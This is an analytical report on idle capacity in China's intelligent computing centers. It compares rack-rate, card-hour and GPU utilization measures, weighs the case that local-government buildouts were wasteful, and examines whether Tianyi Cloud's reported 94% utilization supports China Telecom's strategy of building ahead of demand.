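# Tianyi Cloud and the underused capacity of China's intelligent computing centers

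## What was built, who Tianyi Cloud is, and how idle capacity is measured

An intelligent computing center (智算中心) is a data center that mainly holds GPUs or similar AI chips and uses them to train and run AI models. China has built hundreds of these centers since 2022, and much of their capacity appears to be idle, with national estimates of utilization ranging from 30% to 37%. China Telecom, the state-owned carrier that owns Tianyi Cloud, reports 94% utilization of its own AI capacity. These figures cover different machines and may also define utilization differently. The term has at least three meanings in the Chinese debate, and a center can score well on one and badly on another.

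### What the centers are and who runs them

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms and data centers, officially defined intelligent computing centers in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). The plan distinguishes them from general-purpose data centers and supercomputing centers. Intelligent computing centers combine ordinary processors with AI chips at large scale, and they supply the computing, data and algorithms that AI applications need. The plan puts no number on "large scale", so the definition can cover both a cluster of ten thousand chips and the center in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reports that the Lichuan center launched a tourism model on Huawei hardware.

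Ordinary data centers are also a different business from AI computing, according to *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a report by the research institute 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT). A hosting company provides the building, power and cooling and charges for racks and bandwidth, while its customers supply their own hardware. A seller of AI computing charges for chip time, finished jobs or tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. If the seller owns the chips, an idle hour costs it much more than an empty rack costs a hosting company, because the chips age whether or not anyone rents them.

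Confusing the two has already produced one dubious estimate. A JPMorgan report that circulated in China in mid-2026 estimated that up to 80% of the country's data centers might be idle. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), objected that the estimate lumps traditional hosting, cloud computing and supercomputing together with the new AI centers.

Four groups run the centers. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary in the financial daily Yicai, gives the three state carriers 28% of the market, public cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent 25%, and specialist computing firms 22%. The remaining quarter presumably belongs to companies that local governments own. Besides providing computing, a center can give a municipal company an asset for its balance sheet, bring in policy funds and bank credit, and help the city attract investors. Private newcomers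 also joined in, such as Pingzhi Information, a digital-reading company that bought its way into AI servers in 2023, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (虎嗅网, 2026).

Idle capacity is spread unevenly among these owners. According to 郭, the carriers make money overall, while traditional data center firms, smaller computing firms and local state platforms hold most of the idle capacity. 经济日报's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, makes the same point in nearly the same words, so the two hardly count as separate evidence. An earlier CAICT study, 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), provides better support. It found wide differences in use and singled out centers that local governments or state platforms had led.

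### Where the centers are and how many there are

In 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算), a national program to shift data center construction toward regions with cheap power and a cool climate, though most of the customers remain in the east. Its eight hubs include inland sites in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, as well as the Chengdu-Chongqing area and the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The hubs took more than 80% of new computing capacity in 2025, according to the National Data Administration's annual review, as reported in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026). They also hold more than 80% of the country's AI capacity, according to a CAICT study summarized in *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (文, 2026). Both figures include the eastern hubs, so they don't measure the west's share.

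At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI capacity, 177% more than a year before, according to ministry figures in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. These figures measure what the chips could do at full speed and don't show how much of that capacity was used. By the end of September, the total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, according to 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026), a report on the Xinhua news agency's site.

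AI capacity figures from before 2025 can't be safely compared with later ones. China Daily reported in May 2025 that the ministry put capacity at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Growth of 177% in the year to June 2026 implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025, a ninefold increase in six months, which is too fast to be explained by construction. The most likely explanation is that the figures assume different levels of numerical precision. AI chips perform many more calculations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, and the National Data Administration explicitly assumes 16-bit numbers in its total of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025.

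The number of centers is even less certain. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) cites the National Data Administration for more than 500 in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or in planning. Two months earlier, the Huxiu article that criticized the JPMorgan estimate had counted just over 500 operating, unfinished and planned projects combined. Counts are likely to differ like this because there is no agreed minimum size for a center. On any of these counts, China far exceeded the goal in its 2023 plan, which was 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025.

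### Tianyi Cloud

Tianyi Cloud, also called China Telecom Cloud or CTyun, is China Telecom's cloud business. It became a company on July 1, 2021, according to the World Internet Conference's *Growth Potential award-winning enterprise*, a profile that accompanied an industry prize. It sells public, private and hybrid cloud services across China. For AI, it has built two sites, in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a liquid-cooled cluster of ten thousand domestically developed accelerators. It also runs Xirang, a platform for pooling and scheduling computing capacity.

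China Telecom presents this business as the "national cloud", which in practice means a strategy of serving government and industry with technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Tianyi Cloud has its own operating system and database software, and it advertises a server with only Chinese components. The strategy matters for idle capacity because customers have to adapt their software before they can use Chinese chips, which often makes those chips harder to fill with work than Nvidia's.

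China Daily's 2025 article ranked Tianyi Cloud as the country's largest cloud provider, ahead of Alibaba Cloud, with revenue of 113.9 billion yuan in 2024, but it does not explain what China Telecom counts as cloud revenue. AI computing can account for only a minority of that figure. CAICT estimated the entire Chinese market for AI computing services at just over 130 billion yuan in 2025, a year later, including 50 billion yuan of consumer services such as cloud-based PCs. The institute's market leaders also include Alibaba, China Mobile, Huawei and Tencent, so Tianyi Cloud cannot have had most of that market to itself. Most of its revenue must come from other services, possibly including network connections or integration projects that Alibaba would not book as cloud revenue. The 113.9 billion yuan is good evidence that China Telecom has a huge customer base, but it does little to show that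 the company sells more AI computing than Alibaba.

### Three yardsticks for idle capacity

| Yardstick | What it measures | Latest national figure | Issuer and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rack rate (上架率) | Share of rack space with equipment in it | 71.4% | Industry ministry, June 2026 |
| Card-hour usage rate | Hours of AI-chip time used, divided by hours supplied | 36.8% | CAICT, for 2025 |
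| GPU utilization | How much of the chips' capacity is doing work | About 30% | Inspur's AI research institute, early 2026 |

The rack rate comes from the hosting business, where success means filling the building. Officials also use it to restrain new construction. In 2023, MIIT called for closer vetting of new projects in areas where the rate was below 50%. The rate is a very generous measure of AI work because it counts a server once it is installed in a rack, even if nobody ever switches it on. The 71.4% probably also covers computing centers of every kind, as the official rack counts do.

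A card-hour is one AI chip for one hour. CAICT put the 2025 supply at about 3.8 billion card-hours and use at about 1.4 billion, a utilization rate of 36.8%. The figure has spread through the press but does not appear in CAICT's April 2026 report on AI computing services, although that report treats the card-hour as the standard unit of trade. In November 2026, 经济日报 presented the 2025 rate as current, though the country had far more capacity by then.

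It is also unclear which chips CAICT counted. A year has 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours correspond to about 434,000 chips running around the clock. If those chips made up the whole national stock of roughly 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025, each would need a peak of 1.8 PFLOPS (an EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS). That is almost twice the 16-bit rating of Nvidia's H100, and most chips in Chinese centers are weaker than an H100. The 3.8 billion hours are therefore very unlikely to cover the whole stock. Perhaps CAICT counted only capacity offered to outside customers. In that case 36.8% would be too low for the country as a whole, because it would exclude the clusters that internet companies run for themselves, which are reportedly full. If CAICT instead left out chips that owners had bought but never put into service, 36.8% would be too high.

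The 30% figure comes from the research institute of Inspur, a large server maker. It too has reached readers mostly secondhand. 赛格大道 calls it the average usage rate of computing power, while 郭 calls it the average utilization of GPUs. The difference matters because the figure could be an average over all hours or only over the hours when customers occupy the chips. If customers occupy the chips 36.8% of the time, an average over all hours would mean that occupied chips run at about 82% of capacity, which would be impressive. If the average covers only occupied hours, utilization over all hours is 0.368 × 0.30, or about 11%.

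All three national figures can be true at once, because installed equipment may have no customer, and customers may barely use the chips they have. The largest sites, with clusters of ten thousand chips, generally have rack rates above 70%, by 郭's account, but their servers run at only 25% to 40%. A weaker center in western China, with about a thousand chips, had filled less than half of its racks and used less than 30% of what was in them, so less than 15% of its planned capacity was in use.

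Zhang Jin, who manages solutions at Tencent Cloud, split the low figure differently in a talk at the MWC trade show in Shanghai in 2026, which 虎嗅网 reported. Zhang starts from the capacity on the specification sheet and multiplies it by two factors:

useful output = rated capacity × speed factor × load factor

The speed factor is how fast a chip runs when it has work, relative to its rating. Zhang puts the average at 0.6. The load factor is how fully the chips are occupied, and its average is 0.5. Their product is 0.3, so a center with 100 units of rated capacity delivers 30.

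Only the load factor reflects a shortage of customers, and much of the remaining underuse is an engineering problem. In large training jobs, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, and Tencent Cloud estimates that losing 0.1% of data packets can reduce computing efficiency by about half. Engineering problems can also lower the load factor. When a model answers requests, its memory becomes fragmented, and new jobs cannot get in even though space remains. Zhang's two averages came without the sample behind them, and Tencent Cloud sells services that it says will raise both, so the averages are best read as a rough guide.

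Zhang's 30% and CAICT's 36.8% measure different things, although the Huxiu article treats them, along with Inspur's 30%, as independent confirmations of one fact. Zhang's figure is a share of theoretical output, and no center could reach 100% on it because even a fully booked chip falls short of its rating. CAICT's is a share of time. It is most comparable to the load factor in Zhang's formula, which is 0.5, noticeably higher than 36.8%. The same distinction applies to China Telecom's 94%. If that figure is a load factor, and the company's chips run at Zhang's average speed, they deliver about 56% of their rated capacity.

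## The case that the buildout was wasteful

Critics argue that many centers never had a realistic prospect of customers, and that local officials approved them anyway because their superiors judged them on what they built. Low utilization alone doesn't prove waste, since any large center takes time to fill. But if the critics are right, the idle chips are a predictable result of how China rewards and finances investment, and waiting longer would not have filled the centers.

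*Chine. Des centres de données vides* (Ferrario, 2026) makes the broadest version of the argument. Investment in data centers kept growing in 2026 while investment in factories and infrastructure fell, even though much of the installed capacity was idle. Ferrario blames a system that allocates credit by political priority instead of expected returns, and sees the same problem in the solar panel and electric car industries.

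### Why local governments built without customers

Local officials had performance targets for investment, the number of racks and nominal capacity in PFLOPS, according to 赛格大道. A center could meet all of these targets on opening day without any customers. The companies that might have rented the chips cared about other things, such as the price of a card-hour and the cost of running a finished model.

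Cities also copied one another. Yicai's city research institute found in local five-year plans that 119 cities named AI as a priority, in a country with 293 prefecture-level cities. In 2024 there were 458 tenders for projects related to intelligent computing centers, some of them from counties. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a 1.5 billion yuan center.

Eastern Data, Western Computing gave poorer provinces another reason to build. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a critique in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, reports that even provinces outside the program built data centers. Shaanxi, which has cheap electricity but is not a hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one.

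The program's main selling point was cheap power. Solar projects in the west could sell electricity for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick for the newsletter ChinaTalk, objects that operating costs leave out construction and chips, which make up most of the total cost. Their colleague Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility. On that estimate, even the widest price gap would save roughly 3% of the total. A center would lose as much if its utilization fell from 60% to 58%, so cheap power was a poor reason to move far from customers.

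Subsidies probably mattered less than critics suggest. Huxiu's article on the computing bubble lists several. Hunan refunds 10% of equipment and software costs for centers above 50 PFLOPS, up to 20 million yuan. This directly rewards nominal capacity, but the maximum refund would cover little more than 1% of a project like the one in Dong'e. Hubei and the city of Wuhu issue vouchers toward customers' computing bills, which pay out only when somebody uses the chips. Cheap credit, which Ferrario emphasizes, more plausibly explains projects of this size.

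Investors and local governments also counted on government bodies and state-owned firms as buyers, and so tended to ignore the market, according to a project manager at a server company quoted in a July 2025 Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025). In April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a research body under the NDRC, had complained that many local governments were following their suppliers' sales plans.

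The boom attracted companies with no background in computing, including a maker of monosodium glutamate. Pingzhi Information, the digital-reading company that bought its way into AI servers, announced nine winning bids but signed formal contracts for only three. Hu Rong, who chairs a Wuhu company that invests in data infrastructure, warned that the most dangerous sign was people speculating in GPUs as if they were apartments.

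The central government came to agree with much of this assessment. Xi Jinping asked local officials at a party meeting whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In 2025 the NDRC began a national review of data centers, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. In October it said that, in principle, nobody should build large data centers outside the national hubs.

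Local enthusiasm for computing centers has continued despite these measures. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reports that Shatian, a town in Guangdong, plans a computing park costing 100 billion yuan, and that Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan center. But both are near large cities with many potential customers, so they at least avoid the mistake of building in a remote place for cheap power.

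### What the reports of 2024 and 2025 measured

Complaints about idle centers began soon after the boom did. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites AI Technology Review, which said in late 2023 that builders had "blindly advanced" and overestimated demand, leaving servers idle and forcing some centers to close.

The complaints reached a wider audience in October 2024, when the South China Morning Post reported a glut. Pan's *Tech war* cites a count by CCID Consulting, a government-backed think tank, of more than 250 data centers built or under construction that June. The article's most striking figure is from the State Information Centre, which found that privately held servers used less than 5% of their CPU capacity. This is almost no evidence about intelligent computing centers, because CPUs are ordinary processors and privately held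 servers are presumably machines that companies keep for themselves. The figure also comes from a report on the public cloud, which probably used it mainly to show that companies could save money by sharing servers.

Pan's interviews are more useful. Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, said that some government-backed companies had built centers that now sat idle, and that these tended to be far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. An employee of an AI chip start-up said that provincial governments gave little thought to how a center would operate once finished. Neither gave a utilization rate.

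In December 2024, the Chinese business site 36Kr reported that owners had GPUs they could not rent out. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Caiwei Chen, who interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company. Chen reported that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 centers were finished. Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper, gave similar numbers for late 2024, with nearly 150 projects operating and nearly 400 under construction or in planning. The counts are so close that they may share a source.

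Reuters published the best evidence of the period in July 2025. Its headline estimate, utilization of 20% to 30%, came from four sources and is no firmer than the others. But Reuters also reviewed government procurement documents. State investment in these centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, with another 12.4 billion in the first months of 2025, mostly in Xinjiang, in the far west. Eleven projects were canceled in 2023, and more than 100 in the 18 months before the article appeared. The cancellations suggest that local governments had come to doubt the returns. They also mean that some of the worst projects never spent their full budgets, so the number of announced projects overstates the waste.

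In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, gave the critics some official support. In the study that singled out locally led centers, CAICT wrote that they had yet to deliver their full value, and it urged local governments not to rush in together and duplicate one another's projects. The criticism was politely worded and didn't include a utilization rate. In the same study, CAICT praised a center in Ningbo with utilization above 80%, and said the one in Lichuan was more than 80% full within three months of launching a service based on DeepSeek's models. Local governments can evidently run busy centers, even in a county-level city, but CAICT chose these two as success stories, so they don't show how common such centers are.

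### Where the 80% figure came from

The best-known claim in this debate is that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Caiwei Chen made it famous in MIT Technology Review but credited it to Chinese news outlets, as AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) notes. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* and EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* then repeated the figure and credited MIT Technology Review. All of these articles rest on the same Chinese press reports, so they count as one piece of evidence.

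The wording also changed as the claim was repeated. TechRadar's subheading dropped "up to". By mid-2026, JPMorgan was reporting that up to 80% of China's data centers might be idle, a far larger claim than the original, which was about newly built computing resources. JPMorgan may have had another source, but the resemblance makes that unlikely. Its version mixed ordinary data centers with AI centers, as Huxiu objected in its reply, and left out the age of the sites. A center that opened a few months earlier would have few customers even if its owners had planned well, so the original claim was much weaker evidence of permanent waste than JPMorgan's version.

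Reuters gave 20% to 30% as a general estimate of utilization, but The Strategist applies it only to some data centers in western China, and Huxiu only to some data centers. The Strategist also compares it with an official goal of more than 60%. That goal is probably for rack utilization, because it comes from a 2021–2023 plan that set its growth target in server racks. If so, the comparison mixes two measures of idle capacity, and the country has met the goal, since national rack utilization is now 71.4%.

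### What an idle center costs

The thousand-card center in western China has racks that are less than half full, and its installed cards are less than 30% used. Science and Technology Daily, in a report that Huxiu and Irene and Nick both retell, put the center's running costs at more than 30 million yuan a year.

A thousand cards can supply 1,000 × 8,760 = 8.76 million card-hours a year. The cost of each hour that a customer actually uses is then:

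cost per used hour = annual running cost ÷ (8.76 million × share installed × share used)

The results below are illustrative, not the center's accounts. They assume that a thousand is the planned number of cards, that the rack rate equals the share of cards installed, and that running costs stay at 30 million yuan regardless of how many cards are in use.

| Cards installed | Share of installed card-hours used | Card-hours used per year | Cost per used hour |
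| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100% | 8.76 million | 3.4 yuan |
| 500 | 100% | 4.38 million | 6.8 yuan |
| 1,000 | 30% | 2.63 million | 11.4 yuan |
| 500 | 30% | 1.31 million | 22.8 yuan |

An A800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has rented for about 7 yuan an hour. At that price, the center in the last row would earn about 9 million yuan a year and lose about 21 million. With half of its cards installed, it could break even only if customers rented them almost every hour of the year. The third row assumes instead that the newspaper meant a thousand cards were already installed, and the center loses money in that case too.

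Idle cards need less power, so actual costs at low utilization would be somewhat lower than assumed, but a center with Chinese chips might have to charge less than the A800 price. The largest uncertainty is whether the 30 million yuan includes depreciation, the yearly loss in the value of the chips. Data Center Knowledge gives an estimate of up to 1 billion yuan a year for a center with 1,250 servers, mostly for power and depreciation. With the usual eight chips per server, that comes to as much as 11.4 yuan per card-hour at full use, more than three times the figure for the western center. Huxiu's bubble article says that small western operators lose money below 70% utilization, while a fully equipped center in the illustration would break even at about 49%. Both comparisons suggest that the 30 million yuan leaves out much of the depreciation and that the center's true losses are larger.

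Company accounts show similar trouble, although they rarely report AI computing separately. More than half of 99 listed companies associated with computing rental had lower gross margins in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Leon Technology (立昂技术) expected to lose between 160 and 235 million yuan in 2025, after a profit of about 26 million the year before. In the most direct case of waste among them, Aurora Optoelectronics (奥瑞德) wrote down its entire investment in a computing company whose project had stopped operating.

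Two other companies' losses are weaker evidence of waste. Sinnet (光环新网) lost 759 million yuan in 2025 while adding a record 26,000 racks, with only about 60% of its rack space filled, but it is largely a hosting and cloud company. Pingzhi expected a loss of 130 to 190 million yuan, partly because it planned to change the period over which it depreciates equipment. Its revenue fell from 3.6 billion yuan in 2021, two years before it entered the server business, to 1.4 billion in 2024, so its loss may reflect an earlier decline that AI servers failed to reverse.

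The effect on public finances is harder to judge. The Strategist presents Guizhou, one of the program's western hubs, as the clearest failure, saying its data centers have made no profit despite massive subsidies. It also blames high debts for the province's GDP rank of only 22nd. The ranking is poor evidence, because Guizhou was among China's poorer provinces long before it built data centers. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) reports improved jobs and infrastructure there, but also high local debt, and cites researchers who see only limited economic benefits.

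### How far the case extends

The main reply to the critics is that idle local sites are weak evidence of waste at the companies that do most of the serious AI work. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no cards in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle. According to Huxiu's reply to JPMorgan, high-end capacity is also tight at Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and the main AI clusters of the three state carriers. Parallel Technology (并行科技), a specialist seller of computing power, reports utilization of 90% to 95%.

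These claims are hard to reconcile with the national figures. 郭 estimates that the carriers and public cloud companies together have 53% of the market. If they also have 53% of capacity, CAICT's national utilization rate of 36.8% would mean that they used only 69% of theirs, even if every other center in China stood empty. There are two likely explanations. The market shares may measure revenue, in which case the idle centers hold far more than 47% of capacity. Or CAICT may indeed have left out the internet companies' own clusters. If neither is true, some of the idle capacity must belong to the large companies.

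Remote sites can also succeed. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, with builders such as Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek. The city's internet data services consumed 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average draw of about 0.92 gigawatts. 赛格大道 puts its online capacity in 2025 at about 1.2 gigawatts. Capacity has probably grown since then, and idle servers draw some power, but consumption on this scale would be very surprising if the buildings were mostly empty. Ulanqab is close to Beijing, and companies with their own computing needs built much of the capacity.

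*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls it a lazy assumption that China's data centers are empty. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, and finds that the largest internet company leases a fifth of the national total. This is good evidence that large tenants exist, but it covers data centers of all kinds, and a lease doesn't show how heavily the tenant uses the chips.

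The case that the buildout was wasteful is therefore strong for centers that local governments or newcomers built for prestige or financing, with no large user committed in advance. It is much weaker for the buildout as a whole, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of China's AI capacity is in such centers.

The most hopeful defense of the centers that do fit the description is that somebody may eventually find a use for them. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* compares them to the fiber-optic cables that American companies laid during the dot-com bubble. By some estimates, 85% to 95% of those cables were unused at first, and they later carried the traffic of Google and Netflix. The comparison works reasonably well for the buildings and power connections but badly for the chips, which are a large part of the cost. Nvidia now releases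 a new generation of chips about every 12 months, and some experts expect AI hardware to lose its economic value within two years. A center that waits five years for customers will probably have to replace its chips.

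## The case that building ahead of demand was sound

Defenders of the buildout argue that demand for AI computing can grow faster than anyone can install chips, so a builder who waits for firm orders will be too late. On this view, some capacity has to sit idle now so that there is enough later. China Telecom is a good test of the argument because it has openly followed it and reports that nearly all of its own AI capacity is in use. Its record mostly supports its decision to build, although it has not published a definition of its most important figure. The record is much weaker support for the decisions of local governments that built without customers.

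### What "moderately ahead" means

Ke Ruiwen, China Telecom's chairman, says the company will build computing infrastructure "moderately ahead" (适度超前) of demand. Ke used the phrase at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and again at an industry conference in December. According to reports of the two speeches, Ke did not quantify "moderately" in either, so it is hard to say how much idle capacity would count as a failure.

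China Telecom has applied the phrase to two quite different kinds of asset. In its 2024 annual report, *中国电信股份有限公司 2024 年年度报告*, the phrase introduces a list of new chip clusters. In the summary of its 2025 report, the company uses it for reserves of buildings, power and energy quotas at the national hubs. Securing buildings and power connections early is much less risky than buying chips early, because chips lose their value quickly.

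The company has large reserves of buildings and power. Ke said in July that it had more than 900 data centers with a total capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts. At the end of 2025 its racks accounted for just over 3.2 gigawatts, so the larger figure probably includes backup supply and room for growth. In December Ke announced a gigawatt-scale campus, to add to 16 campuses of about 100 megawatts each.

### What China Telecom built

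In early 2024 China Telecom began a 15,000-chip center in Lingang, a district of Shanghai. It opened the first cluster there, with 10,000 domestic chips, on March 22. That same day, Tianyi Cloud announced eight partners as the first users. It didn't disclose how much capacity they would take, but the center still started better than the local centers that opened with no customers.

A similar cluster in Beijing was running by July 2024, according to Tianyi Cloud's *国云焕新 打出智算“组合拳” 共赢AI新时代* (2024). Hu Zhiqiang, then Tianyi Cloud's chairman, said the company would build its own capacity, mainly near AI companies but also in regions with clean energy, and would connect other owners' capacity through Xirang.

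The latest capacity figures come from China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The table combines them with those in the two annual reports. The last column is the difference between the other two columns.

| Date | Own capacity (EFLOPS) | Own and accessed capacity (EFLOPS) | Accessed from others (EFLOPS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 35 | 62 | 27 |
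| End of 2025 | 46 | 91 | 45 |
| June 2026 | 70.8 | 118.8 | 48 |

The company's own capacity doubled in 18 months, and about a third of it was less than six months old in June 2026. By December, Ke counted six domestic clusters on the scale of ten thousand chips each.

China Telecom has paid for this largely by spending less on everything else. Its capital spending fell from 93.5 billion yuan in 2024 to 80.4 billion in 2025, and Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) gives a plan of 73 billion for 2026. The company plans to spend 35% of that, or about 25.6 billion, on computing infrastructure, an increase of 26%, according to a broker's note summarized in CFi.CN's *中国电信算力投入加码 AI智惠打开成长空间* (2026). China National Radio's business service reported that spending ran ahead of this plan in the first half, when investment in the computing network rose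 97% and made up 48% of the total, though "computing network" and "computing infrastructure" may not match exactly.

In November 2026 China Telecom opened a tender for AI servers capped at 25.788 billion yuan, about as much as its entire computing budget for the year. Caixin's *中国电信前10月智能服务收入超80亿元 将建设GW级算力园区* (2026) links to an earlier Caixin story on this purchase and one by China Mobile, which together exceed 55 billion yuan. Both purchases are for supernodes, groups of chips connected closely enough to work as one large machine. The size of China Telecom's purchase suggests that it expects to keep expanding in 2027.

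The company can absorb the loss if it has misjudged demand. Its short- and long-term debt, excluding leases, was about 8.5 billion yuan in June 2026, compared with equity of 479 billion. A county that borrows 1.5 billion yuan for a computing center takes a far greater risk.

### How much the 94% shows

In its interim results, China Telecom reports that "the utilisation rate of intelligent computing reached 94%" and that AI computing revenue grew 95.0% from a year earlier. The company doesn't define the rate. The same sentence describes four clusters of ten thousand GPUs each, so the 94% might cover only those clusters. The Chinese press, however, generally applies it to all of the company's own capacity. Management's reviews of 2024 and 2025 give no comparable rate, so the 94% can't be checked against a trend.

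The most important question is whether a chip counts as used once a customer has reserved it, or only while it is running.

The speed of the expansion is a reason to suspect that the 94% figure uses the more generous definition. If it applied to all 70.8 EFLOPS at the end of June, about 66.6 EFLOPS were in use. Even if every older chip was busy, about 83% of the 24.8 EFLOPS added since January would also have had to be in use. That is possible if customers had committed to the capacity in advance, but it would be remarkable if the figure measured the time chips spent running.

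Revenue gives some independent support. Ke said in December that revenue from "intelligent services" had passed 8 billion yuan by October, up more than 70%. At 7 yuan an hour, an A800 rated at 0.312 PFLOPS (16-bit) costs about 22 yuan per PFLOPS-hour. If the company's own capacity grew steadily until June and then stayed level, it averaged about 63 EFLOPS. At the A800 price, selling 94% of that capacity for ten months would bring in nearly 10 billion yuan, and selling 37% would bring in less than 4 billion.

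The actual 8 billion is closer to the higher estimate. But it probably includes models, applications and other owners' capacity, and domestic chips may rent for less than this price. A company with mostly idle chips probably wouldn't earn this much, but the comparison can't distinguish 94% from, say, 70%.

The growth rates also need careful reading. China Telecom reported 12.3 billion yuan of "intelligent revenue" for 2025, which included AI and computing services. The newer category must be much narrower, because its growth of more than 70% implies revenue of less than 4.7 billion yuan in the first ten months of 2025. The company gave no yuan amount for the AI computing revenue that grew 95%, so that business could be fairly small.

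Token counts are weaker evidence that China Telecom's chips are busy. The company handled more than 120 trillion tokens in October 2026, or about 3.9 trillion a day. That is under 3% of the 140 trillion a day used nationwide in March, and the national total has probably grown since. If the company's chips were two and a half times as busy as the average and did the same mix of work, its share should have been about 8%. The chips could still be busy, since many customers may rent them directly to run their own models, whose tokens don't appear in the company's count, or the chips may do more training than most. But the figures are also what one would expect if customers had reserved many chips that they barely used.

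### Why low national figures don't contradict it

Even if China Telecom's 94% measured running time, most of China's computing capacity could still be idle. The company owned 70.8 of the country's 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, or 3.2%. If the national average was 36.8% and China Telecom ran at 94%, everyone else averaged about 34.9%, only about two percentage points below the national figure.

The three carriers together are also small by this measure. China Telecom's 2025 summary cites ministry figures that give them just over 94 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision at the end of 2025, about 6% of the national total. Their reported 28% market share must therefore measure something other than installed chips, most likely sales. This makes it more plausible that the carriers are busy while most of the country's capacity is underused.

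Tianyi Cloud's success is limited evidence that building ahead of demand works for other operators. A national carrier with sites in Shanghai and Beijing, an existing sales force and millions of business customers can find users for computing capacity that a county government could not sell.

### Who uses the capacity

Some of the demand comes from China Telecom itself. It trained its Xing-4.1 model on a cluster of ten thousand Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Rated at about 0.8 PFLOPS per chip, such a cluster has a capacity of about 8 EFLOPS, or 11% of what the company owned in June. These chips do real work, but the company decides both how many to buy and how much work to give them, so high internal use is weak evidence of whether outside customers would pay for the capacity.

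Some state customers may also be buying computing to meet a policy goal. China Telecom leads the construction of a shared computing pool for companies owned by the central government, and the State Council has told the whole economy to adopt AI under its "AI+" program. China Telecom doesn't publish how much of its AI capacity goes to its own group, to state bodies or to private firms. Such a breakdown would do more to settle the argument than a more precise utilization rate.

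### Was there a shortage?

Demand outside the state sector has grown very fast. China used about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion a day in March 2026, about 1,400 times as many. Few planners in early 2024 would have forecast this, and a data center sized to the orders of the time would have been far too small.

The token figures still don't show that the whole country was short of chips. Suppose that the average token came from a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time, with two calculations per parameter:

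140 trillion × 80 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 130 EFLOPS

That was about 7% of national capacity in March 2026. Chips that answer requests spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they might reach only 20% of their rated speed. At that speed, the country would have needed about 650 EFLOPS, or a third of its capacity, before allowing for busy hours or training. The result depends heavily on the assumed model size and speed, but it suggests that the country had spare capacity overall, and that this could disappear quickly, since another tripling of demand would use up nearly all of it.

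Some companies did run short of chips. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, suspended new subscriptions, which it would have had little reason to do if it could easily have rented suitable chips. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of the company's cards were idle, which is also consistent with a shortage, although the statement was part of an explanation of heavy spending to investors.

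The companies' spending is more persuasive than the statement. Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three spent more cash than they brought in. They could be wrong about future demand, but they had a strong reason to use spare capacity elsewhere before spending this much. The total excludes ByteDance, the largest spender, which rents about a fifth of national capacity.

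Everlyn and colleagues reject the idea that China's data centers are empty, but they describe high vacancy, fierce price competition and past overbuilding alongside a shortage of AI capacity. In their account, developers built most of the older stock for many small tenants, and AI companies then arrived needing very large sites. A building with plenty of free racks can still be useless to a customer that wants 100 megawatts in one place. The shortage therefore supports the case for building large AI clusters ahead of demand, but not data centers in general.

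### What the fall in profit means

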